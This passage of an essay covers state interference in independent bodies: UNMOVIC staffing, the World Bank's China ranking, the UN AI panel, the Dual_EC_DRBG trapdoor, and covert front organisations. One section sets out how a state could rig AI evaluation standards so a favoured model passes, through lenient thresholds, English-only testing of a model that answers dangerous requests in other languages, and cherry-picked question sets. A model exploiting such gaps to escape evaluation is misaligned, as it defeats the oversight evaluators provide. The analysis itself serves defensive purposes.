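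The United Nations (2000) put this into practice in a plan it issued the following April. The UN would pay the staff and give outside specialists UN contracts when they joined an inspection. Experts whom a government offered free of charge could work there only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from governments, and they could not send any back. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images to check some of what governments told it, and trained its own inspectors from more than 50 countries.

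As a result, governments knew less about the staff. Under the old system, Britain would have chosen the British staff itself. In October 2002, a British minister told Parliament that seven British nationals worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware", because UNMOVIC did not have to tell governments whom it hired (Hansard, 2002).

But UN contracts and Article 100 cannot have been enough by themselves, because the Soviet officials of the 1980s had both. They still depended on Moscow for their nomination, their take-home pay and their next job. UNMOVIC's rules dealt with pay and, in part, with nomination. The Mail & Guardian reported that governments still provided about half the staff and that UNMOVIC recruited the rest through advertisements. The rules did less about the next job. A weapons specialist on a fixed-term contract might well return to a defence ministry, and would know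 that while writing his reports.

Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, preferred the model of the IAEA, which he used to run. According to International Information Programs, he pointed out that its safeguards department had 600 long-term international civil servants. A long career makes an official less dependent on his home government, but Moscow rotated the IAEA's Soviet staff on short contracts, so they would have gained little of that independence.

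The reform also had drawbacks. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. According to de Messieres, some Council members who wanted to placate Iraq pressed Blix not to appoint experienced arms-control specialists. A state that dislikes an inspectorate can demand new, untainted staff to get rid of the people who know the subject best.

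UNMOVIC still relied on governments for intelligence and free U-2 flights. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 until the eve of the 2003 invasion, too short a time to tell whether the new rules would have kept a determined backer out.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

Rules about staff do not help much if a government can pressure the leadership. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments, which are also the Bank's shareholders, advertised good rankings and lobbied over bad ones.

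In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported to the Bank's board on irregularities in the index. It found that a draft of the 2018 edition, prepared in 2017, ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, that the rankings did not reflect their country's reforms. The Bank was asking its members for more capital at the time, and China's support was important.

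According to the review, senior staff in Kim's office asked the Doing Business team how China's position would change under different methods, including counting data from Hong Kong. Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, who had helped create the index, then pressed for specific changes to China's data. The team rechecked its answers for China on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes, and raised some of the scores. The published report ranked China 78th.

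Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. The Fund's board questioned her and WilmerHale, and in October 2021 it found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The evidence that China's ranking was altered is stronger than the evidence against any one person, because the Bank's own earlier review had already moved China back to 85th. The Bank ended the index in September 2021, on the day it published WilmerHale's report.

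China's open lobbying was not misconduct by the Bank, and Bank employees changed the figures in response to their own superiors. Much like Article 100, the Bank's founding articles say that staff owe their duty entirely to the Bank and that members must respect this. An employee could fully comply with that rule and still change China's score, because the request came from inside the Bank. WilmerHale's account shows that a state's interest shaped one result, which is less than capture of the whole Bank.

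Bank staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two years after publication. The Bank could have guarded against them earlier by locking the data before senior managers saw the rankings and recording who asked for any later change and why. Rechecking a result is often right, but managers who recheck only the results an important member dislikes will correct errors in only one direction. If Northmere's director asked for a retest of every poor score for a model from the country that paid half the wages, the published average would be too high even if each retest was sound.

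### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through Resolution 79/325. The panel summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It does not inspect companies or test their models, so it has few secrets to steal. A state would be more interested in the content of its reports, such as their account of the risks of a technology the state exports.

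The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends a list of candidates after an open call for nominations, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

The Assembly approved the first list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection was to the UN having such a role in AI at all, so tighter membership rules would not have resolved it.

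The nationality limit caps any one country at 5% of the seats, which should stop a single state from outvoting the rest. It protects less well against a state that works through other countries' nationals. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Soviet Union could call on about 200 Eastern Bloc employees at the UN in addition to its own, and it tested proposals through people from third countries. The affiliation limit has a similar gap, because two institutes with different names may depend on the same ministry.

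Serving in a personal capacity also offers less protection than the term suggests. The commissioners who advised UNSCOM's chairman, like the panel's members, did not officially represent their countries, but UNMOVIC found that most of them "inevitably" echoed their countries' political views. Panel members generally keep their jobs at universities, companies and institutes, so a professor whose government controls his promotion has a reason to be careful, even if no official ever contacts him. A professor elsewhere who relies on government grants may feel similar but milder pressure.

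Disclosure works best for conflicts that members are willing to admit, such as shares in an AI company or a paid post with a ministry. Someone secretly working for a state would leave that off the form, and a member who merely avoids offending their government may not think they have anything to declare.

One member of the 40-person panel would struggle to get a false claim into a report if the others read it closely. It would be easier to soften the wording or have a paragraph removed, particularly while the report was still in draft. The panel could publish each substantial change to a draft with the name of the person who asked for it. That would expose requests made on a government's behalf, but it would also show the government which of its citizens had resisted. Publishing the changes and the reasons without names would protect those members but make a pattern of requests from one country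 harder to see.

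## Weakening the standard that honest evaluators apply: Dual_EC_DRBG

A hidden change to a draft does more damage when the draft is a technical standard, because every evaluator who later applies the standard repeats the flaw in good faith. A state that makes such a change does not need to control any of the evaluators.

The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the US standards agency, NIST, published in a 2006 standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect American ones, had supplied the method and pressed NIST to include it in the standard. NIST's standards bind only federal agencies outside national security, but companies in many countries also adopt them (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*).

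### How the trapdoor works

Encryption software needs keys that nobody can guess. Physical processes in a computer supply true randomness too slowly for every key, so the software uses a formula to stretch a small amount of it into a long sequence of numbers. Anyone who learns the formula's secret internal number, called its state, can calculate the rest of the sequence.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two of these points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives a point written sP. Computing sP is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP on a curve as large as the standard's.

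NIST published two points, P and Q, as part of the standard. If the secret state is s, the generator computes:

- **Output:** the x-coordinate of sQ, with the first 16 bits removed
- **Next state:** the x-coordinate of sP

On the smallest of the three curves, the state has 256 bits and each step gives up to 240 bits of output.

Now suppose an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. She sees one block of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match no point on the curve, so she discards those. For each of the others she works out the full point from the curve's equation and multiplies it by d. When her guess is right, the point is sQ (or its mirror image, which gives the same x-coordinate), and

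d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state. To find the right guess, the attacker runs the generator forward from each candidate state and compares the result with the next few bytes of real output. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson reported that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment.

The same algebra works with small whole numbers if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Raising a number to the power s replaces multiplying a point by s. With Q = 5 and P = 10, the secret number d is 3, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. This toy generator publishes only the last digit of each output.

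| Secret state s | Full output (5 to the power s) | Published digit | Next state (10 to the power s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 8 | and so on |

An eavesdropper who sees the 7 knows that the full output was 7 or 17. Cubing each number gives 21 and 14 as candidates for the next state. The generator would publish a 4 from state 21 or a 3 from state 14. The generator publishes a 3, so the state is 14, and she can predict the 8 and every digit after it.

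With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trying 1, 2 and 3. On the standard's smallest curve, the number of possible values for d has 78 digits. But whoever chooses the points can get d with little computation by first picking a secret multiplier and using it to compute Q from P. Nobody else can tell from Q whether they did this.

The trapdoor also works on real connections, because a web server sends some random numbers unencrypted before using later ones to make a secret key. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) summarises tests in which researchers put their own points, for which they knew d, into four software libraries. A cluster of 16 processors took under three seconds to break a connection that used one of RSA Security's libraries. Most of the other attacks took between one and three hours, and some would have taken longer because the software mixed in extra data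 that the attacker had to guess.

### How the algorithm became a standard

Academic cryptographers examine NIST's proposals closely, but the NSA first took Dual_EC_DRBG to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ANSI charges too much for most universities to join, and ISO admits only national standards bodies. Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA chose these bodies first to avoid early scrutiny.

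In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved an ISO draft on random numbers that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included it. Two years later, ISO published a standard containing the algorithm.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had kept that private key could easily work out d. Johnson added that Q could also be generated another way, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he had not seen why this was significant.

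Ferguson reported the possible trapdoor to the ANSI committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for certification. In spring 2006, academics showed that the output was biased, meaning that some patterns came up more often than they should. Discarding more bits from each output would have removed the bias and, cryptographers later realised, closed the trapdoor. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted its word, according to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the case for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). NIST published the standard in June 2006.

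Shumow and Ferguson, who both worked at Microsoft, described the trapdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of putting it there on purpose. Schneier (2007) advised readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

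Most cryptographers then assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC_DRBG. In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw. Later that month, NIST advised against using the algorithm. NIST removed the algorithm from a draft in April 2014 and published the revised standard in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

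Dual_EC_DRBG was the default generator in RSA's BSAFE library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied that it had ever made a contract intending to weaken its products.

### Whether the NSA held the key

Mathematically, a suitable d must exist for the standard's points, and anyone who knows it can predict the output, but this does not prove that the NSA knew it. Nobody has published d, and the NSA could in principle have generated Q from a private key and then destroyed the key.

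Felten still considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and the circumstantial evidence is strong. The NSA chose the points, discouraged a safer way of choosing them, and ran a programme whose stated purpose was to create weaknesses of this kind. A March 2007 revision is weaker evidence. It added a step that protected past output if someone stole the generator's internal state, but also made the trapdoor work in cases where extra data had previously defeated it. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have protected past output better, but the committee may have chosen the clumsier one for innocent reasons, as committees sometimes do.

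Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave a different account in 2014. He said the agency wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow and ugly. He added that other users could choose their own points. His account would explain why the NSA wanted its own points in the standard, but it is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA and does not explain why Johnson could not talk about the alternative.

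People other than the designer can also exploit a trapdoor. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for private network connections, announced that unknown attackers had added code to its software. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney et al., 2016) found that the attackers had changed the constant Q, which let them decrypt traffic just by listening to it. CIO reported that Juniper's repair restored the old value. Even a customer who fully trusted the NSA therefore had reason to object to the design, since an intruder could take over the trapdoor by replacing one constant.

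### Why laboratories certified products that contained it

NIST runs a validation programme in which accredited laboratories check that encryption products carry out approved algorithms correctly. More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG. The laboratories may have made no mistake, because they tested whether a product gave the results that the standard prescribed, and a product with the NSA's points did.

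The validation rules helped keep the trapdoor in place. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own P and Q, but a company that replaced the NSA's points to protect its customers could not get the validation certificate that federal buyers required.

*The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) explains that a certified product typically needed a generator from NIST's list, which included three alternatives to Dual_EC_DRBG. Dark Reading reported that most of the validated products included more than one generator, so the count of 50 overstates how many systems relied on Dual_EC_DRBG. Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer, thought the practical harm might be small but the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

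Hiring a second laboratory would not have exposed the flaw. If Northmere and five competitors apply the same bad standard, they should all reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make that answer look more reliable.

### The 2014 review of NIST

NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an advisory board, to investigate what had gone wrong. Seven outside experts, including Felten and Rivest, each wrote a report for the committee. Felten concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively" to the NSA instead of using its own judgement. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. Kelsey, who later became one of the standard's two named authors, wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" in a note on an early draft passage about the algorithm's security, and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

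NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trapdoor, but should have asked whether a NIST standard ought to contain any algorithm in which a trapdoor was possible. The second question is much better for any standards body because it can be answered with mathematics, without judging the NSA's motives. Dual_EC_DRBG would have failed that test in 2005.

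NIST had some reason to trust the NSA. In the 1970s the agency had strengthened part of an earlier encryption standard, DES, against an attack that academics discovered only years later. But it had also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break. The NSA's record of useful advice was therefore poor evidence that its next advice was honest.

The law also required NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could take a dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and Kostyuk and Landau think the defence secretary would usually have won. A 2010 agreement dropped this procedure.

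The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, be able to reject the NSA's advice, and hold open competitions where appropriate. NIST had already held one to choose DES's replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Cryptographers around the world publicly tried to break the 15 entries. Two Belgians designed the winner, which NIST approved in 2001. NIST's work on random numbers began only a few years later but relied on the much less public ANSI process.

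Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, described the changes NIST was making. NIST would name NSA co-authors, who had previously appeared only in the acknowledgements, and answer every comment in public. It would also require public analysis of any algorithm from the NSA. Kelsey thought such procedures might help but were mostly not enough, and he put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST.

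The review explains NIST's conduct better than the NSA's. Nobody from the NSA attended the experts' main meeting, and Felten noted that some relevant documents were still awaiting legal clearance. NIST recovered, and Kostyuk and Landau found that it remained the leading source of international cryptographic standards, partly because nobody else could replace it.

### Similar weaknesses in AI evaluation standards

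An AI evaluation standard is unlikely to contain anything as precise as d, but a state could still influence the details so that a particular model passes.

One way to weaken a standard is through its thresholds. Suppose a standard classes a model as dangerous only if it completes a test cyberattack in more than half of its attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would pass. Yet an attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

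Leaving tests out of the standard could have a similar effect. A committee might limit testing to English to save money, which would suit a state whose leading model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in another language. Northmere could follow every instruction and honestly report that the model had passed.

The choice of test questions is probably the closest parallel to the choice of Q. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analysed how much work an attacker would need to do to find a curve that had a secret weakness but still met the public's criteria. In Felten's simple example, if one curve in a million is secretly weak, an attacker needs about a million tries to find one. Someone drafting an AI standard could likewise write 1,000 plausible sets of questions, privately test the favoured model on all of them, and propose the set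 on which it looked safest, and every question in that set might be reasonable.

Outsiders would be more likely to notice these flaws than to find d. Anyone can read a threshold, and a rival evaluator can try other questions. Bad intent would be harder to prove, though, because a lenient threshold may reflect an honest disagreement about risk.

Several groups now write the rules for AI evaluation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, publishes voluntary guidance. ISO has a joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts working with the AI Office wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models. Frontier developers still set many of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own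 safety policies.

This spread makes it harder for one state to corrupt everything at once, but a flaw can pass from one body to another, as Dual_EC_DRBG did. ISO's AI committee works through national standards bodies, so an independent researcher usually has to join a national delegation to take part. If nobody on a committee has tested frontier models, the committee could come to depend on one well-staffed delegation, much as NIST depended on the NSA.

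Open drafting would help, but it has greater drawbacks in AI than in cryptography. Developers can train their models on published test questions, and some questions about weapons are unsafe to publish. Felten suggested that NIST could have chosen P and Q at random in a public ceremony. An AI standards body could similarly draw its questions by lottery from a large confidential pool after developers submit their models. This would prevent anyone from hand-picking the final set, though a delegation that wrote most of the pool would still strongly influence it.

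## Front organisations and covert funding

Legislators and journalists listen to campaign coalitions because they seem to speak for independent citizens, so a state that wants to use one has to hide its involvement. The state can found a coalition itself, secretly fund an existing one, or control a single officer inside one.

Suppose Northmere joins a coalition of sixty groups that campaigns for compulsory testing of AI models. If a foreign ministry secretly founded the coalition, the director and the treasurer would probably know. The ministry could choose its leaders and set its policy while most member groups remained sincere. The ministry would struggle to keep the coalition credible, though, because people eventually notice when a body never disagrees with one government.

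If campaigners founded a coalition and a ministry later funded it through a friendly foundation, only the people who dealt with the foundation would need to know about the ministry's role. The ministry could pay for the projects it liked and receive reports on them, but it could not easily change what the coalition's members believed.

The ministry might instead control only the coalition's secretary, without anyone else knowing. It would get whatever the secretary could see or do alone, which in a small office might include the membership list, the agenda and the first draft of every public letter. It would lose all of this if the secretary changed jobs.

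### The World Peace Council and Generals for Peace

The World Peace Council, founded in 1950, was the best-known Soviet front. It campaigned for disarmament and consistently took the Soviet side. Julian Lewis, a British Conservative politician who has long opposed the disarmament movement, quotes a description of it from a March 1981 report of the UN's Economic and Social Council: "a disguised instrument of one country's foreign policy". UN reports often record what delegates said, so the description may have been one government's opinion.

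The Peace Council's senior staff almost certainly knew whose interests they served, and its affiliates in communist countries could not have opposed their own governments. Many of its Western supporters simply wanted fewer nuclear weapons. The council could fill conferences and collect signatures, but its reputation made it hard to persuade officials in NATO governments.

Retired NATO officers were much more credible. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983. The next year Gerhard Kade interviewed eight retired officers for a book called *Generals for Peace*. A communist publisher in Cologne brought it out in June 1981, and the eight then founded a group of the same name. Kade ran its office in West Berlin until 1983, when Michael Harbottle, a British brigadier, took over in London. By 1984 the group had 13 members from nine countries, including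 a former president of Portugal, according to a Daily Telegraph article that Julian Lewis reproduces.

East Germany's state security service, the Stasi, helped to create and finance the group. The details are hard to recover because most records of the Stasi's foreign intelligence directorate no longer exist. *Stasi Operations* explains that researchers have to look for traces in the files of the Stasi's domestic departments.

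There is little public evidence that the officers knew of the Stasi's role. They could easily have learned that their publisher was communist, and the Telegraph reported this five years before the Berlin Wall fell. They also had their own reasons to object to the missiles. A sympathetic account in Das Blättchen (2026) describes them as soldiers who put preventing a nuclear war above the traditional interests of their profession. This may well be right even though the Stasi was involved, because the Stasi did not need to change the officers' minds if it could help bring them together and pay for their work.

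An administrator has a lot of influence in a group like this. Thirteen retired officers in nine countries could not easily meet to write a statement, so whoever prepared the draft and arranged the travel could steer them without giving anyone an order.

The group gained attention, including from the New York Times in 1982, but NATO began deploying the missiles as planned in 1983. Whether Moscow controlled the much larger movements against nuclear weapons, such as the American freeze campaign, is a separate question.

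### CIA money and the National Student Association

The United States created fronts too, but it also secretly entered existing organisations, as Bunk notes. The best-documented example is the United States National Student Association, a federation of student governments founded in 1947. *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (Warner, 1999) is the CIA's own secret history of the arrangement, and the National Archives holds a copy declassified in 2023. Warner worked for the CIA, but his account is unflattering to it.

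The National Student Association wanted to compete abroad with the Soviet-backed International Union of Students but could not find the money. One supporter complained that State Department officials "just sigh and look depressed", according to Warner. The CIA stepped in, with the approval of every president from Truman to Johnson. It gave money through foundations for the Association's salaries, travel and other costs, and used the Association to gather intelligence on foreign students for 17 years, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Spying on Students*.

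Very few students knew that much of the Association's money came from the CIA. Each year the agency invited the newly elected president and international vice-president to a meeting, and told them about the funding only after asking them to sign secrecy agreements. According to The Daily Beast, they could go to prison for up to 20 years if they told anyone, so an officer who was horrified by the news could not safely warn the members who had elected him. Former leaders, some of whom worked for the CIA, helped keep the Association's activities within the limits of American interests.

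Within those limits, the Association acted independently. Its vice-president for national affairs sat on the board of a leading civil rights group for several years, and its support for racial integration angered student governments in the South, as Warner records. Hugh Wilford, a historian interviewed in Spyscape's *The Mighty Wurlitzer*, says that the private groups the CIA used often had their own ideas about how to fight the Cold War, and that the agency could not always control them.

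The funding network was the arrangement's weak point. Some of the foundations were genuine charities that passed on CIA money, and others existed only on paper, in lawyers' offices. In August 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, publicly named one of the genuine charities and eight other funds that had paid into it. The CIA stopped using the eight but could not erase the record of their past payments. Several foundations had also filled in their tax forms incorrectly, which left the names of CIA conduits in public files.

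Michael Wood, who had worked for the Association, tipped off reporters at Ramparts, a left-wing magazine, and they checked his tip against the foundations' records. In 1964 the Rabb Foundation gave the Association $6,000 to pay off a debt and received $6,000 from one of Patman's eight funds. Another suspect foundation gave Rabb $15,000, and Rabb soon passed the same amount to the patron of a second group with rumoured CIA ties. By matching such payments, the reporters traced the money back to the paper foundations without interviewing anyone who ran them.

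The CIA had many warnings that its covert funding could be exposed. Its general counsel raised the danger in 1962. An October 1966 study for the agency found that its grants stood out because they were unusually large and clustered in the small field of international activities. Warner concludes that by 1961 the network had grown too big to hide. A student group that spent large sums needed a donor it could name in public, and every named donor left a record.

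CIA money also reached the International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' organisation in Geneva that campaigned for the rule of law. The Commission survived the scandal and still works on human rights. The funding gave any government criticised in its reports an easy way to dismiss them, although it does not show that the reports were false.

### The Katzenbach rule

President Johnson appointed a committee in February 1967, as the story broke. Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official at the State Department, chaired it, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, was one of its three members. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson* forwarded the committee's report in March.

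The committee recommended that no federal agency give "any covert financial assistance or support, direct or indirect" to the nation's educational or private voluntary organisations. Johnson accepted this, and agencies had until the end of the year to end such support.

The committee wanted to remove any suggestion that secret money shaped the views of private groups, and to convince foreigners that American groups abroad really were private. More than a thousand such groups may have been working overseas. The CIA had funded only a small fraction of them, but a foreign official had no simple way to tell those from the rest.

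A footnote to the report allowed exceptions to the ban on covert funding for overriding reasons of national security. Each exception needed the approval of an interdepartmental committee and the consent of the secretaries of state and defence, and was allowed only if open funding was unavailable. Educational, philanthropic and cultural organisations could never qualify. Helms signed the report but recorded his concern about the consequences of announcing the ban publicly in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*. According to *Memorandum From the Secretary of the 303 Committee (Jessup)*, during 1967 the CIA had to submit every project that the rule might cover "under the widest interpretation".

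The rule was still one government's promise about its own conduct, and officials enforced it in private. Its wording covers only American organisations, so a body in Geneva such as the Commission of Jurists would fall outside it. It also could not stop the Soviet Union from funding anyone.

The committee's other proposal may be more useful to AI safety groups. It thought private work abroad deserved public money and suggested an open fund under independent management. Its model was the British Council, which got 90% of its money from the government but drew 21 of its 30 members from private life. A coalition that takes a publicly disclosed government grant will still face questions about its independence, but it can't be accused of hiding the grant.

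### Government-organised NGOs at the United Nations

A government-organised non-governmental organisation, or GONGO, is registered as independent but tied to a state. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined 106 organisations from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan that held consultative status at the UN. This status lets an organisation enter UN buildings and speak at the Human Rights Council in Geneva. ICIJ concluded that 59 of the 106 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

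ICIJ counted an organisation if it met any of three tests: the state provided most of its money, a current government or party official held a leading post, or it had made pro-China statements at the UN. Only 28 organisations met two or more. The test about statements is the weakest, because people can praise their government sincerely or out of fear. But at least 46 of the 59 organisations counted had officials among their leaders, so at most 13 can have been included for their statements alone.

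Charters are firmer evidence of party or government control than speeches. *UPR Stakeholders’ Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, used them to identify groups run by Chinese Communist Party or government departments. Under one foundation's charter, for example, a branch of the party's United Front Work Department oversees its operations. ICIJ found that 12 organisations let the party intervene in decisions, which can include appointing leaders or approving large donations.

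China's foreign ministry has openly supported these groups, saying in 2020 that it had "vigorously supported and guided" Chinese NGOs to become active at the UN. When ICIJ asked about them, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington did not answer directly, and said that China had contributed constructively to global human rights governance. ICIJ's *Officials respond as China Targets highlights Beijing’s tactics to silence dissent* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who rejected "groundless accusation, vilification and smears", but he was defending China's law enforcement rather than the groups. The China Society for Human Rights Studies, the most active of the groups, told ICIJ that it was simply an academic institution, but its secretary-general is also the human rights director of the party's propaganda department.

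The number of Chinese NGOs on the Human Rights Council's lists of speakers rose from three in 2018 to 33 in 2024. At one 2024 session on China's own record, groups that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) classed as government-organised filled five of the ten NGO slots. ICIJ found no statement by any of the Chinese NGOs that criticised China.

They have had less obvious success in changing decisions. In 2022, nearly 1,000 organisations, including 20 Chinese NGOs with UN status, signed an open letter urging the UN's human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, not to publish her findings on Xinjiang. She published them. The Human Rights Council then voted narrowly against debating the subject, after President Xi had telephoned several heads of state. His calls probably had much more effect than the letter.

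Intimidation may be the more serious harm. Activists said people with NGO passes photographed them and their screens inside the UN building. In March 2024, 15 activists arranged to meet Bachelet's successor in a nearby office because several were afraid to enter the UN. Just before the meeting, four strangers who claimed to represent a Chinese human rights association arrived and asked to come in. Fewer Chinese human rights defenders now take part in UN work than at any time on record, according to the UN's human rights office. GONGOs are only part of the explanation, since China has also detained activists, including Cao Shunli, who died in custody in 2014.

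The UN's human rights office told ICIJ that it could not sort "authentic" NGOs from others because the distinction was unworkable and open to abuse. The objection is reasonable, because member states decide which NGOs get consultative status, and a diplomat on the responsible committee can delay an application by asking a question. China asked 18% of all the questions put to applicants from 2020 to 2024, according to ISHR, a Geneva group that trains human rights activists. A power to exclude inauthentic groups could easily fall to governments that would use it against their critics.

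### The Patrick Ho case

The China Energy Fund Committee gained UN consultative status in 2011. It described itself as a Chinese think tank and had offices in Hong Kong and Virginia. CEFC China, a Shanghai energy conglomerate, funded it, and Patrick Ho ran it day to day.

Ho used the think tank's UN status to meet people who could help the company. In 2014 he asked a former president of the UN General Assembly to introduce him to someone who knew Idriss Déby, the president of Chad. That December Ho and a company delegation gave Déby gift boxes containing $2 million in cash. Déby angrily refused the money, and Ho's side then claimed it was a donation to Chad. Ho also cultivated Sam Kutesa, a Ugandan minister who was serving as president of the General Assembly. In 2016 the think tank wired $500,000 to a foundation that Kutesa had chosen, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Patrick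 Ho, Former Head Of Organization Backed By Chinese Energy Conglomerate, Sentenced*.

A New York jury convicted Ho of bribery and money laundering in December 2018, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Ho*, Sullivan (2020) upheld the conviction and noted that the company got no oil deal in Chad and apparently completed none in Uganda.

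The case shows how useful UN accreditation can be to someone who wants introductions. Ho mentioned his think tank's status when he first wrote to Kutesa's office, and a minister might well have answered an oil company's representative more cautiously. The evidence at trial concerned a company's commercial interests, so the case does not show that the Chinese state used the think tank.

The UN withdrew the China Energy Fund Committee's consultative status only after Ho's conviction. The United States requested the withdrawal in January 2019, and the think tank did not reply to the complaint. India called for better checks on applicants. Russia thought withdrawal might be premature because Ho could still appeal, according to the United Nations (2019). ECOSOC's *Withdrawal of consultative status of the non-governmental organization China Energy Fund Committee* (2019) is dated 6 June, more than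 18 months after Ho's arrest.

### What the sponsors gained and who bore the cost

There is no good evidence that any of these organisations changed a major government decision, but their sponsors made smaller gains. The CIA received information about young foreigners who might later run their countries, and Ho obtained meetings. The Stasi helped to lend a NATO officer's authority to an argument that suited Moscow. A state that wanted to stop a particular AI law would probably get more from direct diplomacy or trade pressure than from a front, but it could use a front to learn which legislators were wavering and what the campaigners planned to do next.

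Exposure mostly hurt people who had known nothing. A student who had sent the Association honest notes on a conference in 1960 learned seven years later that the notes might have reached an intelligence service. The foreign students named in the notes had more to fear, particularly if their governments were hostile to the United States. The Soviet Union quickly used the revelations in its propaganda, as the US National Archives recounts, and American groups that had never taken CIA money had to answer for them too. Exposure did not change the merits of the retired generals' objections to the missiles, but it let opponents dismiss those objections without discussing missiles.

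An AI safety coalition would face the same problem if a reporter discovered that a foreign ministry had paid its secretary. A developer with a bad result from Northmere could then try to discredit that result by pointing to Northmere's name on the coalition's letters.

### What makes a coalition easy to use

Many coalitions let any group join, which helps them look representative. A state could set up ten small groups and have all of them apply. Checking applicants takes staff that a coalition may not have. Even at the UN, applications for consultative status rose from 440 in 2014 to 820 in 2019, with no extra staff to process them. A coalition could let anyone support its campaigns but give votes only to groups that have published accounts and a record of work. This would also deny votes to some honest new groups, which often have neither.

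An organisation that depends on one donor is subject to that donor's influence, even if nobody mentions this. According to an account by one of the Student Association's leaders, which Warner cites, the leaders seem to have become more willing to do without the CIA once they had raised enough money elsewhere to think the Association could survive. A coalition could cap the share of its budget that comes from any one source. It should also ask where an unfamiliar foundation gets its money, since a foundation that receives $50,000 from an obscure fund and promptly gives the coalition $50,000 may be only a conduit. Ramparts' reporters found that pattern in public records, where a treasurer could have found it earlier. Anonymous donations make this check harder, but some donors have honest reasons to want anonymity, such as fear of harassment.

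A small secretariat saves money but may leave one person in charge of the bank account, the contacts and the drafts. Ho had roughly this position at his think tank. Requiring two people to approve each grant and each public statement would help, but it would not have been enough at the Student Association, where two officers knew about the money and both had signed secrecy agreements. All members need to see the accounts, and no officer should be able to accept money on terms that must be kept secret from them.

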